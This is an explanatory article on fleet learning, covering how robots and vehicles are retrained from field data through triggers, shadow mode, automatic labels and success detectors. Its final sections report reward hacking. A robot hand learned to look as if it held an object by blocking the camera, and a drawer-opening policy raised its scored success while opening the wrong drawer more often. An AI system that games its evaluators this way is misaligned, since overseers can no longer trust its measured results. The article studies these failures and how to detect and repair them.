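# Fleet learning: updating deployed robots and vehicles from field data

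## What fleet learning is and how it differs from a single robot learning

Fleet learning is a way of improving robots and vehicles already in service. Machines in daily use upload recordings of what they sense and do, a central computer uses the pooled recordings to retrain the program that controls them, and the operator sends the new program back to every machine. Driverless taxis, cars with driver assistance, warehouse arms and research robots all use some version of this. The program, called a *policy*, turns what a robot senses into what it does, and is usually a neural network. A *fleet* is a group of machines that run the same policy or closely related versions of it. *Field data* are recordings of those machines in real use, as opposed to staged demonstrations or simulation.

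Engineers collect field data because the places where robots work differ from the places where they are trained. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, gives the example of a kitchen robot that trained in a laboratory and then encounters a slightly higher counter, fruit of different shapes and a transparent cocktail shaker. Nobody can reproduce every kitchen in advance, but a large enough fleet will eventually work in a great many of them.

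### The loop, followed through one dropped package

The loop has six steps: record, select, label, train, test and release. Amazon's Robin arms make a good example. Each arm uses suction cups to lift packages out of a pile on a conveyor belt and sets them on small mobile robots, which carry them off for sorting. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, described how Amazon trained part of the arms' software on real picks. Suppose that a seller starts shipping goods in a slick, half-rigid envelope that no Robin arm has handled before, and one arm drops it. (The envelope is invented. The numbers below are Amazon's.)

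1. Record. The arm's work cell stores a color image and a depth image of the pile, the type of arm and gripper, and the outcome of the pick.
2. Select. Most picks succeed, so a random sample would contain very few drops. About 6% of picks failed in the data that Li and colleagues used for evaluation. For training they deliberately took more failures, 59,646 against 335,226 successes, or about 15%.
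3. Label. Training needs a verdict on each recording. For a pick the verdict is simple, since the package either reached the mobile robot or did not. It does not include the cause, however. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of failures to things their model had no information about, such as worn suction cups, and more pictures of envelopes will not repair a suction cup.
4. Train. The model takes in features such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of cups touching it, and it estimates the probability that a given pick will hold. Once the training data contain enough of the new envelopes, the model gives low scores to the spots where they slip.
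5. Test. A retrained policy that has not yet been released is a *candidate*. Amazon scored its models on picks kept out of training, then gave each method of ranking picks a small share of the fleet's real work, about 1.16 million picks apiece. The best learned ranking succeeded on 93.73% of them and the best hand-written rule on 92.28%.
6. Release. The new version goes to the whole fleet, and an arm in another building that has never met the envelope now lifts it from a better spot. Amazon's learned ranking handled more than 200 million packages in production during the period that the paper covers.

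Amazon retrained only one component of a policy, a model that ranks possible picks. Other software proposes the picks and checks the arm's path for collisions. Later Amazon work, *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), let a model adjust the picks themselves. In test work cells, this cut failed picks by 20% over more than two million attempts, compared with picks from hand-written rules.

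Li and colleagues concluded that retraining on more recent data improved their model, but the evidence is mixed. On picks near the center of a package, the newer model ranked a random success above a random failure 75.5% of the time, against 72.5% for the older one, but its training set was also much larger. On picks spread over the whole package, the newer model did no better (80.2% against 80.7%). Deliberately adding off-center picks to the training data raised the whole-package figure to 84.8%, so which picks went into the data seems to have mattered at least as much as how recent they were.

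Engineers often call this kind of organized loop a *data engine*, and Tesla's is the best known. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, calls it a "flywheel". Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists nearly the same steps for its cars: automated systems and rider feedback flag driving that could be better, the company extracts the relevant data, software labels it, and the retrained models go through simulation and then a safety review.

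### What training does to a policy

An *episode* is one attempt at a task from start to finish, such as one pick or one folded shirt. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation $s$, and training changes those probabilities. There are two main ways to train a policy.

*Imitation learning* uses examples of good behavior, usually from a person steering the robot, and makes the actions in those examples more likely. It can also use *interventions*, when a person takes over from the policy or corrects it. *Reinforcement learning* uses outcomes. If $y$ is 1 when an episode succeeds and 0 when it fails, training tries to raise the average $y$ over the policy's episodes. It doesn't need anyone to show the robot the right movements.

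A fleet produces relatively few expert demonstrations and many ordinary attempts, some of them bad. Reinforcement learning can learn directly from a dropped envelope, while plain imitation learning gains little from it unless a person demonstrates a better grip. The two methods also work well together. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes a Google experiment in which instructors first guided several robot arms by hand to open doors. The arms then practiced by trial and error, each on its own door, and their combined experience trained a single policy on a central server. After a couple of hours, that policy could open a door with a handle that none of the arms had seen.

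Many newer systems start from a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. A VLA comes with broad but unreliable skills, and fleet learning is one way to make them reliable.

The new policy usually reaches the machines as an *over-the-air update*, new software sent over a network. These updates also carry hand-written code, maps and settings, so when a whole fleet misbehaves after an update, the timing alone does not show that learning from field data was the cause.

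### From Tesla's claim to robots that update while they work

In October 2015 Tesla switched on its Autopilot driver assistance, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." According to *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015), the cars sent driving data to Tesla's servers, and Tesla trained its algorithms on the data, tested them and built them into later software. No car learned by itself. Some of the data went into detailed road maps, which are useful to every car but are not a policy.

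Laboratory robot arms followed within months. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between 6 and 14 arms at Google try to grasp household and office objects more than 800,000 times over two months. The arms began with random movements, which worked 10% to 30% of the time. The team retrained the shared network four times during the collection, and by the end about 70% of attempts succeeded. Earlier researchers had already proposed pooling data from many robots, under names such as "cloud robotics". Levine and colleagues argued that robots in real use would supply the best training data, because those data would most resemble what the robots meet next.

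By 2026 several research groups were retraining VLAs while the robots worked. *SOP* (2026), another AGIBOT project, did this with robots that restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Larger systems with 16 and 96 robots followed the same year. Researchers organized the sessions, and people were at hand to step in or reset the scene, so the conditions were still unlike those a product would face in a customer's kitchen.

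### Three differences from a robot that learns alone

A single robot can also learn from its own work, and the whole process can stay in one building. Fleet learning differs in where the data come from, how many machines run the resulting software, and when they start running it.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AGIBOT's kitchen example, points out that any one robot meets only a small part of the conditions that the whole fleet meets. A type of envelope that one arm sees twice a year may turn up somewhere in the fleet every day. Pooling data also makes a policy less dependent on the quirks of one machine. In Google's grasping experiment, the arms had slightly different camera angles and their grippers wore down unevenly, which pushed the network towards grasps that did not depend on one exact setup. By contrast, *Learning from Fleet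 Experience* (2026), which describes the 96-robot system, reports that on the harder tasks, training with human corrections on a single robot could leave the policy worse than before. The suggested explanation is that the policy had fitted itself to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, but the experiment did not test this separately.

Some of the benefit is speed. In a restocking test, *SOP* reached an 80% success rate in 173.6 minutes with one robot and in 71.7 minutes with four, though the four used more robot time in total (287 robot-minutes). After three hours, the four robots had a success rate of 92.5%, against 80.5% for the single robot. They had also had roughly four times the practice, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the variety of their experience and how much from the amount.

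Pooling data across a fleet has drawbacks. Robin work cells differ in their arms, grippers and surfaces, so a grip that holds in one may slip in another. A wrong label or a faked recording from one site can affect the policy that every site runs. Recordings of homes and streets also leave the place where they were made, which need not happen when a robot learns alone.

The second difference is that all the machines share the resulting behavior. The main benefit is that a robot that contributed no data still gets the skill, including one that leaves the factory tomorrow. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested this on two robots that had supplied no training data, and their success rate on the phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. (Both were the same model as the others, so the result is little evidence about robots of a different build.) The risk is that the machines also share weaknesses.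 A hundred arms running one policy will tend to drop the same package, whereas arms that had each learned alone would tend to drop different ones. This is a *correlated failure*, meaning the same fault in many robots because they share a policy or some other dependency. Retraining can also cause a *regression*, where the new version gets something wrong that the old version did correctly. For example, a fix for envelope handling at one warehouse may make the robots worse at boxes in another that never had trouble with envelopes.

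An over-the-air update can correct a known fault on every machine within a short time, without a workshop visit. It can spread a new fault just as quickly, perhaps before anyone has reported the first case, and people who work or drive alongside the machines may find that familiar behavior has changed overnight. If every machine switches at once, no group remains on the old version for comparison. The operator can limit these risks by updating a few machines first and waiting before updating the rest. This slows the rollout, but I think most people who have stood next to a robot arm that can lift 35 kilograms would accept the delay.

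### Three update rhythms

Most vehicle fleets update their driving policy through periodic, tested releases. The cars collect data continuously, but the policy on the road stays fixed until the company approves a new one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that a separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. The retrained driver then goes through simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes. The new version reaches the road only after the company's safety framework has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates. Both documents are Waymo's accounts of its own process. Between releases, every car can keep making a known mistake.

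Research fleets update almost continuously. In *SOP*, each robot uploads every episode as soon as it ends. A central learner trains on a mixture of new episodes and older demonstrations and keeps publishing new versions of the policy, which typically reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds. A robot switches versions only at a safe point, such as between episodes, because a change during an episode would spoil the recording. Wang and colleagues sent out a new policy every 50 training steps. In both published procedures, new versions go to the robots without being tested first, so the main protection is a person standing by to take over. That is workable for 16 robots in a research session, but it would not suit a taxi fleet.

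Updating more often does not always improve learning. *Learning from Fleet Experience* compared three update intervals with 16 robots on phone packaging. The success rate was 75.0% with an update every 100 training steps, 86.7% with one every 500 and 80.0% with one every 1,500. Each figure rests on 120 trials, so the gap between the 500-step and 1,500-step results could be chance. The larger gap between the 100-step and 500-step results is less likely to be chance. The proposed reason for it is that, with updates every 100 steps, the robots gathered too little experience under each version before the next one replaced it.

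In the remaining approach, what a robot learns stays on that robot. This suits details specific to one place, such as the height of a counter or the habits of a household, and it keeps mistakes from spreading to other robots. RLT, for example, leaves a large pretrained policy unchanged and trains a small correction on top of it from a single robot's experience, so a robot could in principle take tested releases from the fleet and still keep its own local adjustment. On a phone-charging task, RLT reached 75.8% and the fleet method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* reached 97.5%, but the two methods also used different algorithms and amounts of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling experience. Local learning also makes testing harder. Once every robot has its own correction, the maker no longer has a single policy to check before release, and testing one robot gives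 less evidence about how another will behave.

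## Which field data robots record, select and upload

Most recordings in a large fleet never leave the machine. Cameras produce data faster than most networks can carry it, and people can review only a small fraction of what arrives. Operators therefore write rules to select which moments to upload. These rules limit what the next policy can learn, because a central learner can use only the recordings that reach it.

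### Why a fleet cannot upload everything

The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* came close to uploading everything, so they give a good idea of the cost. A typical phone-packaging episode took up 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot finished one about every four minutes. For the whole fleet that makes

$$\frac{96 \times 1.58\ \text{GB} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{240\ \text{s}} \approx 5\ \text{gigabits per second}.$$

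The robots had a dedicated link of 30 gigabits per second to the cloud, and the recordings used about a sixth of it. At the same rate per robot, recordings from about 570 robots would have filled the link. It also had to carry the live camera images that cloud servers used to compute the robots' movements. One day's session of 9,834 episodes came to about 15.5 terabytes, if they were all of typical size. Each time step held three small images of 224 by 224 pixels. These were apparently uncompressed, since 3,500 steps of 0.45 megabytes add up to almost exactly the 1.58 gigabytes of a typical episode.

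Each robot in the study needed to upload about 53 megabits per second continuously, and few kitchens have a dedicated link. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take ten and a half minutes to send one episode, and by then the robot would have finished two more. Compression would help a great deal, but it may make the recordings less useful for training. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), a robot that streamed its cameras to a remote computer needed about 100 megabits per second and reached 80% accuracy on its task. Compressing the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second lowered the accuracy. That experiment tested live control, so it doesn't show how much compression harms recordings meant for training.

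Cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, estimated in a talk transcribed in CEO Interviews' *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026) that Tesla's fleet can produce roughly 500 years of driving data every day. Most of it is uneventful highway driving, and Elluswamy said that collecting all of it and filtering it afterwards would be a tremendous waste.

The 96 robots uploaded nearly everything, but they sent an episode only after an operator had labeled it a success or a failure. If a robot's software crashed partway through an episode, the system discarded the recording. This made little difference with 30 faults in nearly 10,000 episodes, but on a less reliable fleet it would remove breakdowns from the training data.

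### What triggers look for

A *trigger* is a rule or small model on the robot that decides which moments to save and upload. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, writes the data side of the loop as

$$\mathcal{B}_k = \text{Collect}(\pi_k, \mathcal{A}_k), \qquad \mathcal{D}_{k+1} = \mathcal{D}_k \cup \text{Curate}(\mathcal{B}_k).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\mathcal{A}_k$ the rule for what to acquire, $\mathcal{B}_k$ the resulting batch and $\mathcal{D}_k$ the training data so far. Triggers are part of $\mathcal{A}_k$. Two sets of triggers on the same fleet in the same week would give two different training sets. (The policy appears inside "Collect" as well, because its own choices affect what the robot meets, and that biases the data even when the triggers are good.)

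Human intervention is an obvious trigger for recording, because something was probably going wrong and the recording usually includes what the person did instead. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, uses its remote operators' interventions to train the next version of its model, according to Physical Intelligence (2026), the company that supplies the model. Sirius-Fleet, a research system that the survey describes, calls a person earlier, when a model predicts that the robot's next actions are likely to fail. But people also take over because they are impatient or want a different parking space, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over.

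Robots can automatically select clips on which two models disagree. If a car's camera network detects a truck and its radar does not, at least one of them is wrong, so the clip is worth reviewing. The same check works for two cameras with overlapping views, or for an old and a new version of a network. It misses cases where both models make the same mistake.

A mismatch between a model's prediction and what happens next is a similar signal. If the model predicts that the car ahead will keep its lane and the car swerves within two seconds, the software can detect the error without a human label. This check is less useful for errors such as misreading a parking sign, which may have no visible consequence for hours.

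Engineers can query the fleet for rare objects that a network is known to miss. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts how Tesla's software had trouble even with stop signs, despite their bold color and distinctive shape. If engineers find that a network misses signs half hidden by leaves, they can train a small classifier on a few examples and send it to the fleet to find more. Code Compass' *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* explains this design from a Tesla patent, though the patent does not prove that every car runs it. The classifier reads features that the car's main network has already computed, so it needs little computing power, and the car uploads the data when the classifier's score passes a threshold. The car can also switch classifiers on by location, for example running a tunnel-exit classifier only near tunnels.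 Because the classifiers work separately from the driving software, engineers can send out a new one within minutes.

Suppose one clip in 100,000 contains a half-hidden stop sign, and the query's classifier catches 90% of those but also fires on one in 1,000 of the others. From 10 million clips, the fleet uploads 90 of the 100 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the uploads show a half-hidden sign, but an uploaded clip is still about 900 times more likely to show one than a clip picked at random. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more signs.

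Random sampling is the least efficient way to find rare events. In the same example, 10,000 random clips would have only a 10% chance of containing a half-hidden sign. But a random sample shows how common things are, which triggered data cannot, and it may contain a type of error that nobody thought to look for.

### Shadow mode and Tesla's data engine in 2021

*Shadow mode* means running a new model on a deployed machine without letting it act, and comparing its outputs with what happened. Companies use it to test software before release, and it is just as useful for finding data. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the best-known example in a 2021 conference talk. Tesla was removing radar from its cars and wanted a network to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone. The procedure below combines the accounts in TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains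 why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*.

1. Engineers trained a first network on a starting dataset and installed it in customers' cars. It received the camera images, but its outputs did not reach the steering or the brakes.
2. While the driver or the existing software drove, the new network made its own estimates.
3. Software compared these with the older network, the radar and the driver's behavior.
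4. Triggers picked out inconsistencies, along with scenes that engineers already considered difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof.
5. Back at Tesla, larger networks and human reviewers labeled the clips. Engineers turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the dataset and retrained the network.
6. The retrained network went back into the cars in shadow mode, and the cycle began again.

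After seven rounds, Tesla had 221 triggers, developed over about four months, and a 1.5-petabyte dataset of one million 10-second clips with six billion labeled objects. At the 36 frames per second that NVIDIA reported, each clip has 360 frames, so six billion labels come to about 17 per frame, and many of them must be the same car labeled in multiple frames.

The million clips add up to about 2,800 hours of video. Elluswamy estimated in 2026 that Tesla's fleet drives 500 years' worth of hours a day, which is about 2,800 hours of driving every minute. Uploading video of all that driving would produce more than two exabytes (two million terabytes) of data a day, at the 2021 dataset's average of 1.5 gigabytes per clip.

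Karpathy said that the camera-only network outperformed the earlier combination of cameras and radar. This compares two complete systems, so it does not isolate the triggers' contribution. Karpathy doubted that software could invent the triggers. He said that general-purpose triggers would not match the ways the network fails, and that it takes a person to guess, for example, that tunnels will be a problem.

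A more basic limit of shadow mode as a source of data is that a difference between the network and the driver does not show which of them was right. The driver may have braked for a pedestrian the network missed, or braked unnecessarily to read a shop sign.

### What operators disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Tesla still selects data in much the same way, although one large network now turns camera images directly into driving commands. In an October 2025 talk transcribed in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy listed explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant checks of the model's predictions against what happened. Those checks partly provide the automation that Karpathy doubted, because nobody has to think of a scenario, such as tunnels, in advance. Tesla also builds its evaluation sets from selected clips, because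 a random sample would be mostly uneventful highway driving.

According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, attribute better handling of complex traffic lights to training on hard examples from the fleet. Tesla also attributes better handling of objects that hang or lean into the car's path to infrequent events found in fleet data. The notes give no figures for either improvement.

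Waymo relies more on judging the driving afterward. Besides its Critic model, it uses reports from riders and local communities, which are valuable because they come from outside the car's own software. Waymo once depended on recordings of skilled human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds that collection. The company argues that driverless operation exposes situations that a human driver would resolve without noticing. Tesla's published examples of rare events came largely from people driving manually. Such recordings capture what other road users do but not the driving policy's own mistakes.

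### Does more deployment mean better data?

In January 2026 Elon Musk said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data for safe driving without supervision. The fleet has since passed that mark, but Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) pointed out that this does not make the cars autonomous. Mileage is a poor measure of how varied the data is. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety document for European regulators, acknowledges that the company cannot yet sort fleet-wide telemetry directly by every condition that affects crash risk, and that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, time of day or scene difficulty.

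It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that most deployed robots produce little data that helps with new tasks. To be useful, a robot has to succeed in 97% to 99.9% of attempts or more, and the easiest way to reach that rate is to narrow the task. A robot doing such a narrow task rarely encounters anything new. When it does, the person who steps in demonstrates only one way to recover and leaves the rest of the problem unexplored.

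As a policy improves, useful failures become rarer. A robot that finishes an episode every four minutes and succeeds 90% of the time fails about every 40 minutes. At 99.9%, it fails about every 67 hours. Ninety-six such robots would together produce a failure about every 42 minutes, so a larger fleet can make up for the scarcity, but only if it grows by about the same factor as the failure rate falls. Extra robots doing the same job in identical cells will mostly repeat the same few failures.

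Companies with robots in the field have some evidence that field data helps. Weave Robotics folds laundry for customers in San Francisco using Physical Intelligence's models. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's pretraining, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50% per load. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't distinguish between customers' laundry and anything Weave may have recorded in practice sessions. Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, argues more broadly in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* that the oddities that keep a robot below 99.9% appear only in production, and that the industry throws most of that data away. Nomagic has an obvious interest in this argument, since it already has robots in warehouses.

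The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Weave's result concerns doing the same job more reliably, while It Can Think mainly doubts that deployment teaches a robot other jobs. For reliability, the evidence favors field data if it is well chosen. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested this selection with 16 robots. After each failure, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, searched the fleet's successful episodes for the most similar moments, and trained more heavily on those. The policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials. Without the search, and with successful episodes sampled evenly, it succeeded in 64.2%, which was worse than before this training. With the search on, 96 robots did better than 16, so more data also helped.

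Homes and open roads are the strongest counterexamples to the concern that field data is repetitive, and It Can Think accepts both as exceptions. Households keep buying new objects and leaving them in new places, and vehicles encounter other people's mistakes in traffic. It Can Think also cited Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which still carried human monitors, as a sign that driving data alone had not been enough. Elluswamy reported that Tesla was offering rides there without monitors by February 2026, but this does not show how much of the progress came from fleet data. Home data may prove harder to use because, as *Physical AI* observes, these loops have worked best where software can easily detect success, and software can detect a dropped package much more easily than it can judge whether a bedroom is tidy.

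However many new cases a fleet encounters, it can lose those that fire no trigger. Suppose that the old network, the new network and the radar all fail to detect a cyclist, and the driver passes safely without changing course. Because the systems agree and the driver does not intervene, no trigger fires and the recording is lost. A classifier that reads the main network's features may not help either, if those features hold no trace of the cyclist. Random samples and public complaints reveal some of these cases, but slowly. Waymo and Tesla also create rare events in simulation, and Waymo, after more than 200 million driverless miles, considers it impossible to find every unusual case on the road.

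## Automatic labels and success detection, and their errors

Most training methods need a label for each recording. For cars, the label usually gives the position, size and motion of each vehicle and pedestrian in the scene. For robots that handle objects, it usually records whether the episode succeeded. In a large fleet, software produces many of both kinds of label, and the next policy is trained on any errors they contain.

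### Labeling a road scene with hindsight

Labeling software in a data center has more time than a car in traffic, which must detect objects immediately, and it can use the complete recording instead of only the current and earlier frames. Suppose a parked van hides all but the rear corner of another car. Two seconds later, the recording vehicle has passed the van and its sensors pick up the whole side of the hidden car. The software can measure the car in the later frames and draw the correct box around it in the earlier ones. Training on those earlier frames then teaches the onboard network to recognize a car from one corner.

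Waymo's version of this works on point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser sensors produce. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that first combines several frames to find objects, and further models that then refine the box around each object using views from different moments. The labels were much better than those of onboard detectors and about as good as human labels. But if the hidden car never comes into clear view, the later frames add nothing.

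### How software decides whether a robot succeeded

A *success detector* is a model that judges from recordings whether an episode achieved its goal. Amazon's arms hardly need one, but success is harder to judge when a robot folds a shirt. Many recent detectors use a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

RoboJev, a detector that Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released openly, is a typical example. It takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. It then computes a score $z_1$ for the answer "true" and $z_0$ for "false", and turns them into a probability of success (leaving out two tiny correction terms):

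$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}}.$$

Chen set the constant $T$ to 0.9 using labeled examples, so that the probabilities would match how often episodes succeed. An episode with a probability above 0.5 counts as a success.

A single verdict at the end of a three-minute task does not show which movements helped, so *progress models* score the episode as it goes along. This gives training much more frequent feedback, as *TOPReward* (2026) explains. Robometer is a widely used progress model. It was trained to predict how far along the task is in each frame and to pick the better of two recordings, according to *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026). It outputs both a progress score and a success label. Engineers call a model a *reward model* when training tries to raise its score, whether it scores progress or only the final result.

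### How often vision-language models are wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), the broadest test so far, ran 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes recognized and the share of failures recognized, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. The detectors did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated.

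Newer models do better on some recordings. On attempts by one type of low-cost arm, Chen measured 93.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 91.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. On recordings from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera, they scored 77.8% and 73.9%. Chen had not tuned either model for the first set, so the second set is probably harder to judge. RoboJev, which was trained on recordings from the first setup, scored 95.2% on the first set and 78.2% on the second. The model it was built from scored 88.1% and 79.4%, so the extra training helped on the first set but not on the second. On FailBench, all five purpose-built failure detectors similarly scored below the general models they came from, two of them only slightly.

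Balanced accuracy does not show which way a detector errs. In this report, a *false positive* is a failed episode labeled a success, and a *false negative* is a successful episode labeled a failure. Some papers reverse these terms. *Guardian* (2025), which describes a purpose-built detector, reports a 9% "false-positive" rate that refers to successes flagged as failures. *OSCAR* (2026) checked GPT-5 against human labels on 100 real-robot clips, half of them successes. GPT-5's error rates are very different from those of Guardian and RoboFAC-7B, another purpose-built detector.

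| Detector | Tested on | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in *OSCAR* | 100 real-robot clips | 10% | 34% |
| Guardian, in *Guardian* | Execution failures in four test sets | 24% | 9% |
| RoboFAC-7B, in *FailBench* | 60 real-robot clips | 0% | 93% |

RoboFAC-7B caught every failure because it labeled nearly everything a failure. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy, but 79.7% of the clips in their test set were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have been almost as accurate.

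Individual mistakes can be basic. *RoboReward* (2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave full marks to an episode that ended with a toy monkey still hanging above the towel it belonged on, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot did open the drawer. Navasardyan and colleagues noticed that models tended to call unclear attempts successes, though they based this on an informal reading of mostly one model's reasoning. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's written reasoning described the apple as clearly inside the bowl.

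### Failure labels get less reliable as the policy improves

Take a detector that passes 95% of true successes and catches 80% of true failures, which is better than most of the detectors above. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the share of flagged failures that are real is

$$\frac{0.80\,(1-p)}{0.80\,(1-p) + 0.05\,p}.$$

Out of 1,000 episodes by a policy that succeeds half the time, the detector flags 400 of the 500 failures and 25 of the successes, so 94% of the flagged episodes are failures. When the policy succeeds 95% of the time, the detector flags 40 of the 50 failures and about 48 successes, so only 46% of the flagged episodes are failures. With GPT-5's error rates from the table, that share would be 12%.

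This matters for methods like the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which uses each failure to choose what to train on next. If the example detector had labeled the paper's phone-packaging task, 81% of flagged failures would have been real at the initial success rate of 79.2%, but only 22% at the final rate of 98.3%. At that final rate, the method would mostly have been choosing training data in response to successful episodes.

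Success labels become more accurate over the same period. At a 50% success rate, 83% of the episodes that the detector labels as successes are real successes, and at 95% nearly 99% are. Labeling errors are therefore less of a problem for a team that only imitates successful episodes than for one that learns from failures.

The detector also distorts the measured success rate, which is $0.20 + 0.75p$ when the true rate is $p$. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time appears to succeed 57.5% of the time, one that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed about 91% of the time, and a perfect policy would appear to fail in 5% of episodes. An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting 0.20 and dividing by 0.75. But the error rates may change, because training tends to remove the obvious failures first, and the remaining ones may be those that a camera shows poorly.

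### Errors that average out and errors that training amplifies

If the example detector makes its mistakes at random, at the same rates whatever the robot did, the average label for a way of grasping that succeeds with probability $p$ is $0.20 + 0.75p$. A better grasp therefore still gets a better average. The difference in average label between good and bad grasps shrinks by a quarter, so detecting it as reliably takes roughly $1/0.75^2 \approx 1.8$ times as many episodes.

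Systematic errors depend on what the robot did. If a detector regularly labels one kind of failure as a success, more data makes the average more precise but does not correct it. Training on those labels then makes that failure more common.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) shows how much the scorer can matter on real robots. It used progress scores to decide which recorded moments a policy should imitate most, and ran 60 trials per task. With scores from Qwen3-VL, a general VLM not tuned for the job, success at taking a tissue out of a box rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 46.7% to 18.3%. A scorer specialized for robot tasks improved success on all four tasks tested.

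Some systems reward a robot only when its progress score passes the highest value so far, so a single score that is too high can spoil an episode. If the model estimating progress mistakes one object for another and gives a score of 90% when the robot is really at 30%, the robot earns nothing for its next stretch of real progress. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) describes this problem and adds a correction step for it.

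A policy can also learn to look successful on camera without doing the task. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a well-known 2017 case in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare short video clips. Because the people saw the scene from only one angle, the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. People judged these clips without an automatic detector, so human judgment can still be fooled when the person sees only the camera's view.

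Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect with automatic reward models in *CriticHack*. The task was to open the middle drawer. They trained a policy in simulation to raise Robometer's success score, then ran it on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
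| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Anyone watching only the success rate would have seen an improvement. In the simulated tests a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect.

The explanation starts from a common training goal, which is to raise the reward $r$ without moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_0$. In the ideal case, the trained policy produces an episode $\tau$ with probability

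$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. When the change is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all episodes together 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures, such as never getting hold of a handle, with a mixture of right and wrong drawers. The wrong drawer didn't have to score higher than the right one.

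Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were obvious. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. Robometer could detect that a drawer had opened but had trouble identifying which one the instruction meant. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this weakness. These were small experiments with drawers and stacked cubes, not a deployed fleet, but a robot working in a kitchen would also have to tell drawers apart.

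### What better labels cost

Luo and colleagues found that a fairly small test can predict this problem. They ran the starting policy 120 to 512 times, labeled the results and checked whether wrong-object failures scored above the episodes they could replace. The prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training. A training run took 5,040 episodes, so the test adds about a tenth or less to the number of episodes. Outside simulation, a person also has to label the videos.

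They also found a repair that works in simulation. After each episode, software moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, redrew the images and scored the redrawn ones. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of the real-arm trials and succeeded about as often as before. It is hard to redraw a recording from a customer's kitchen this way.

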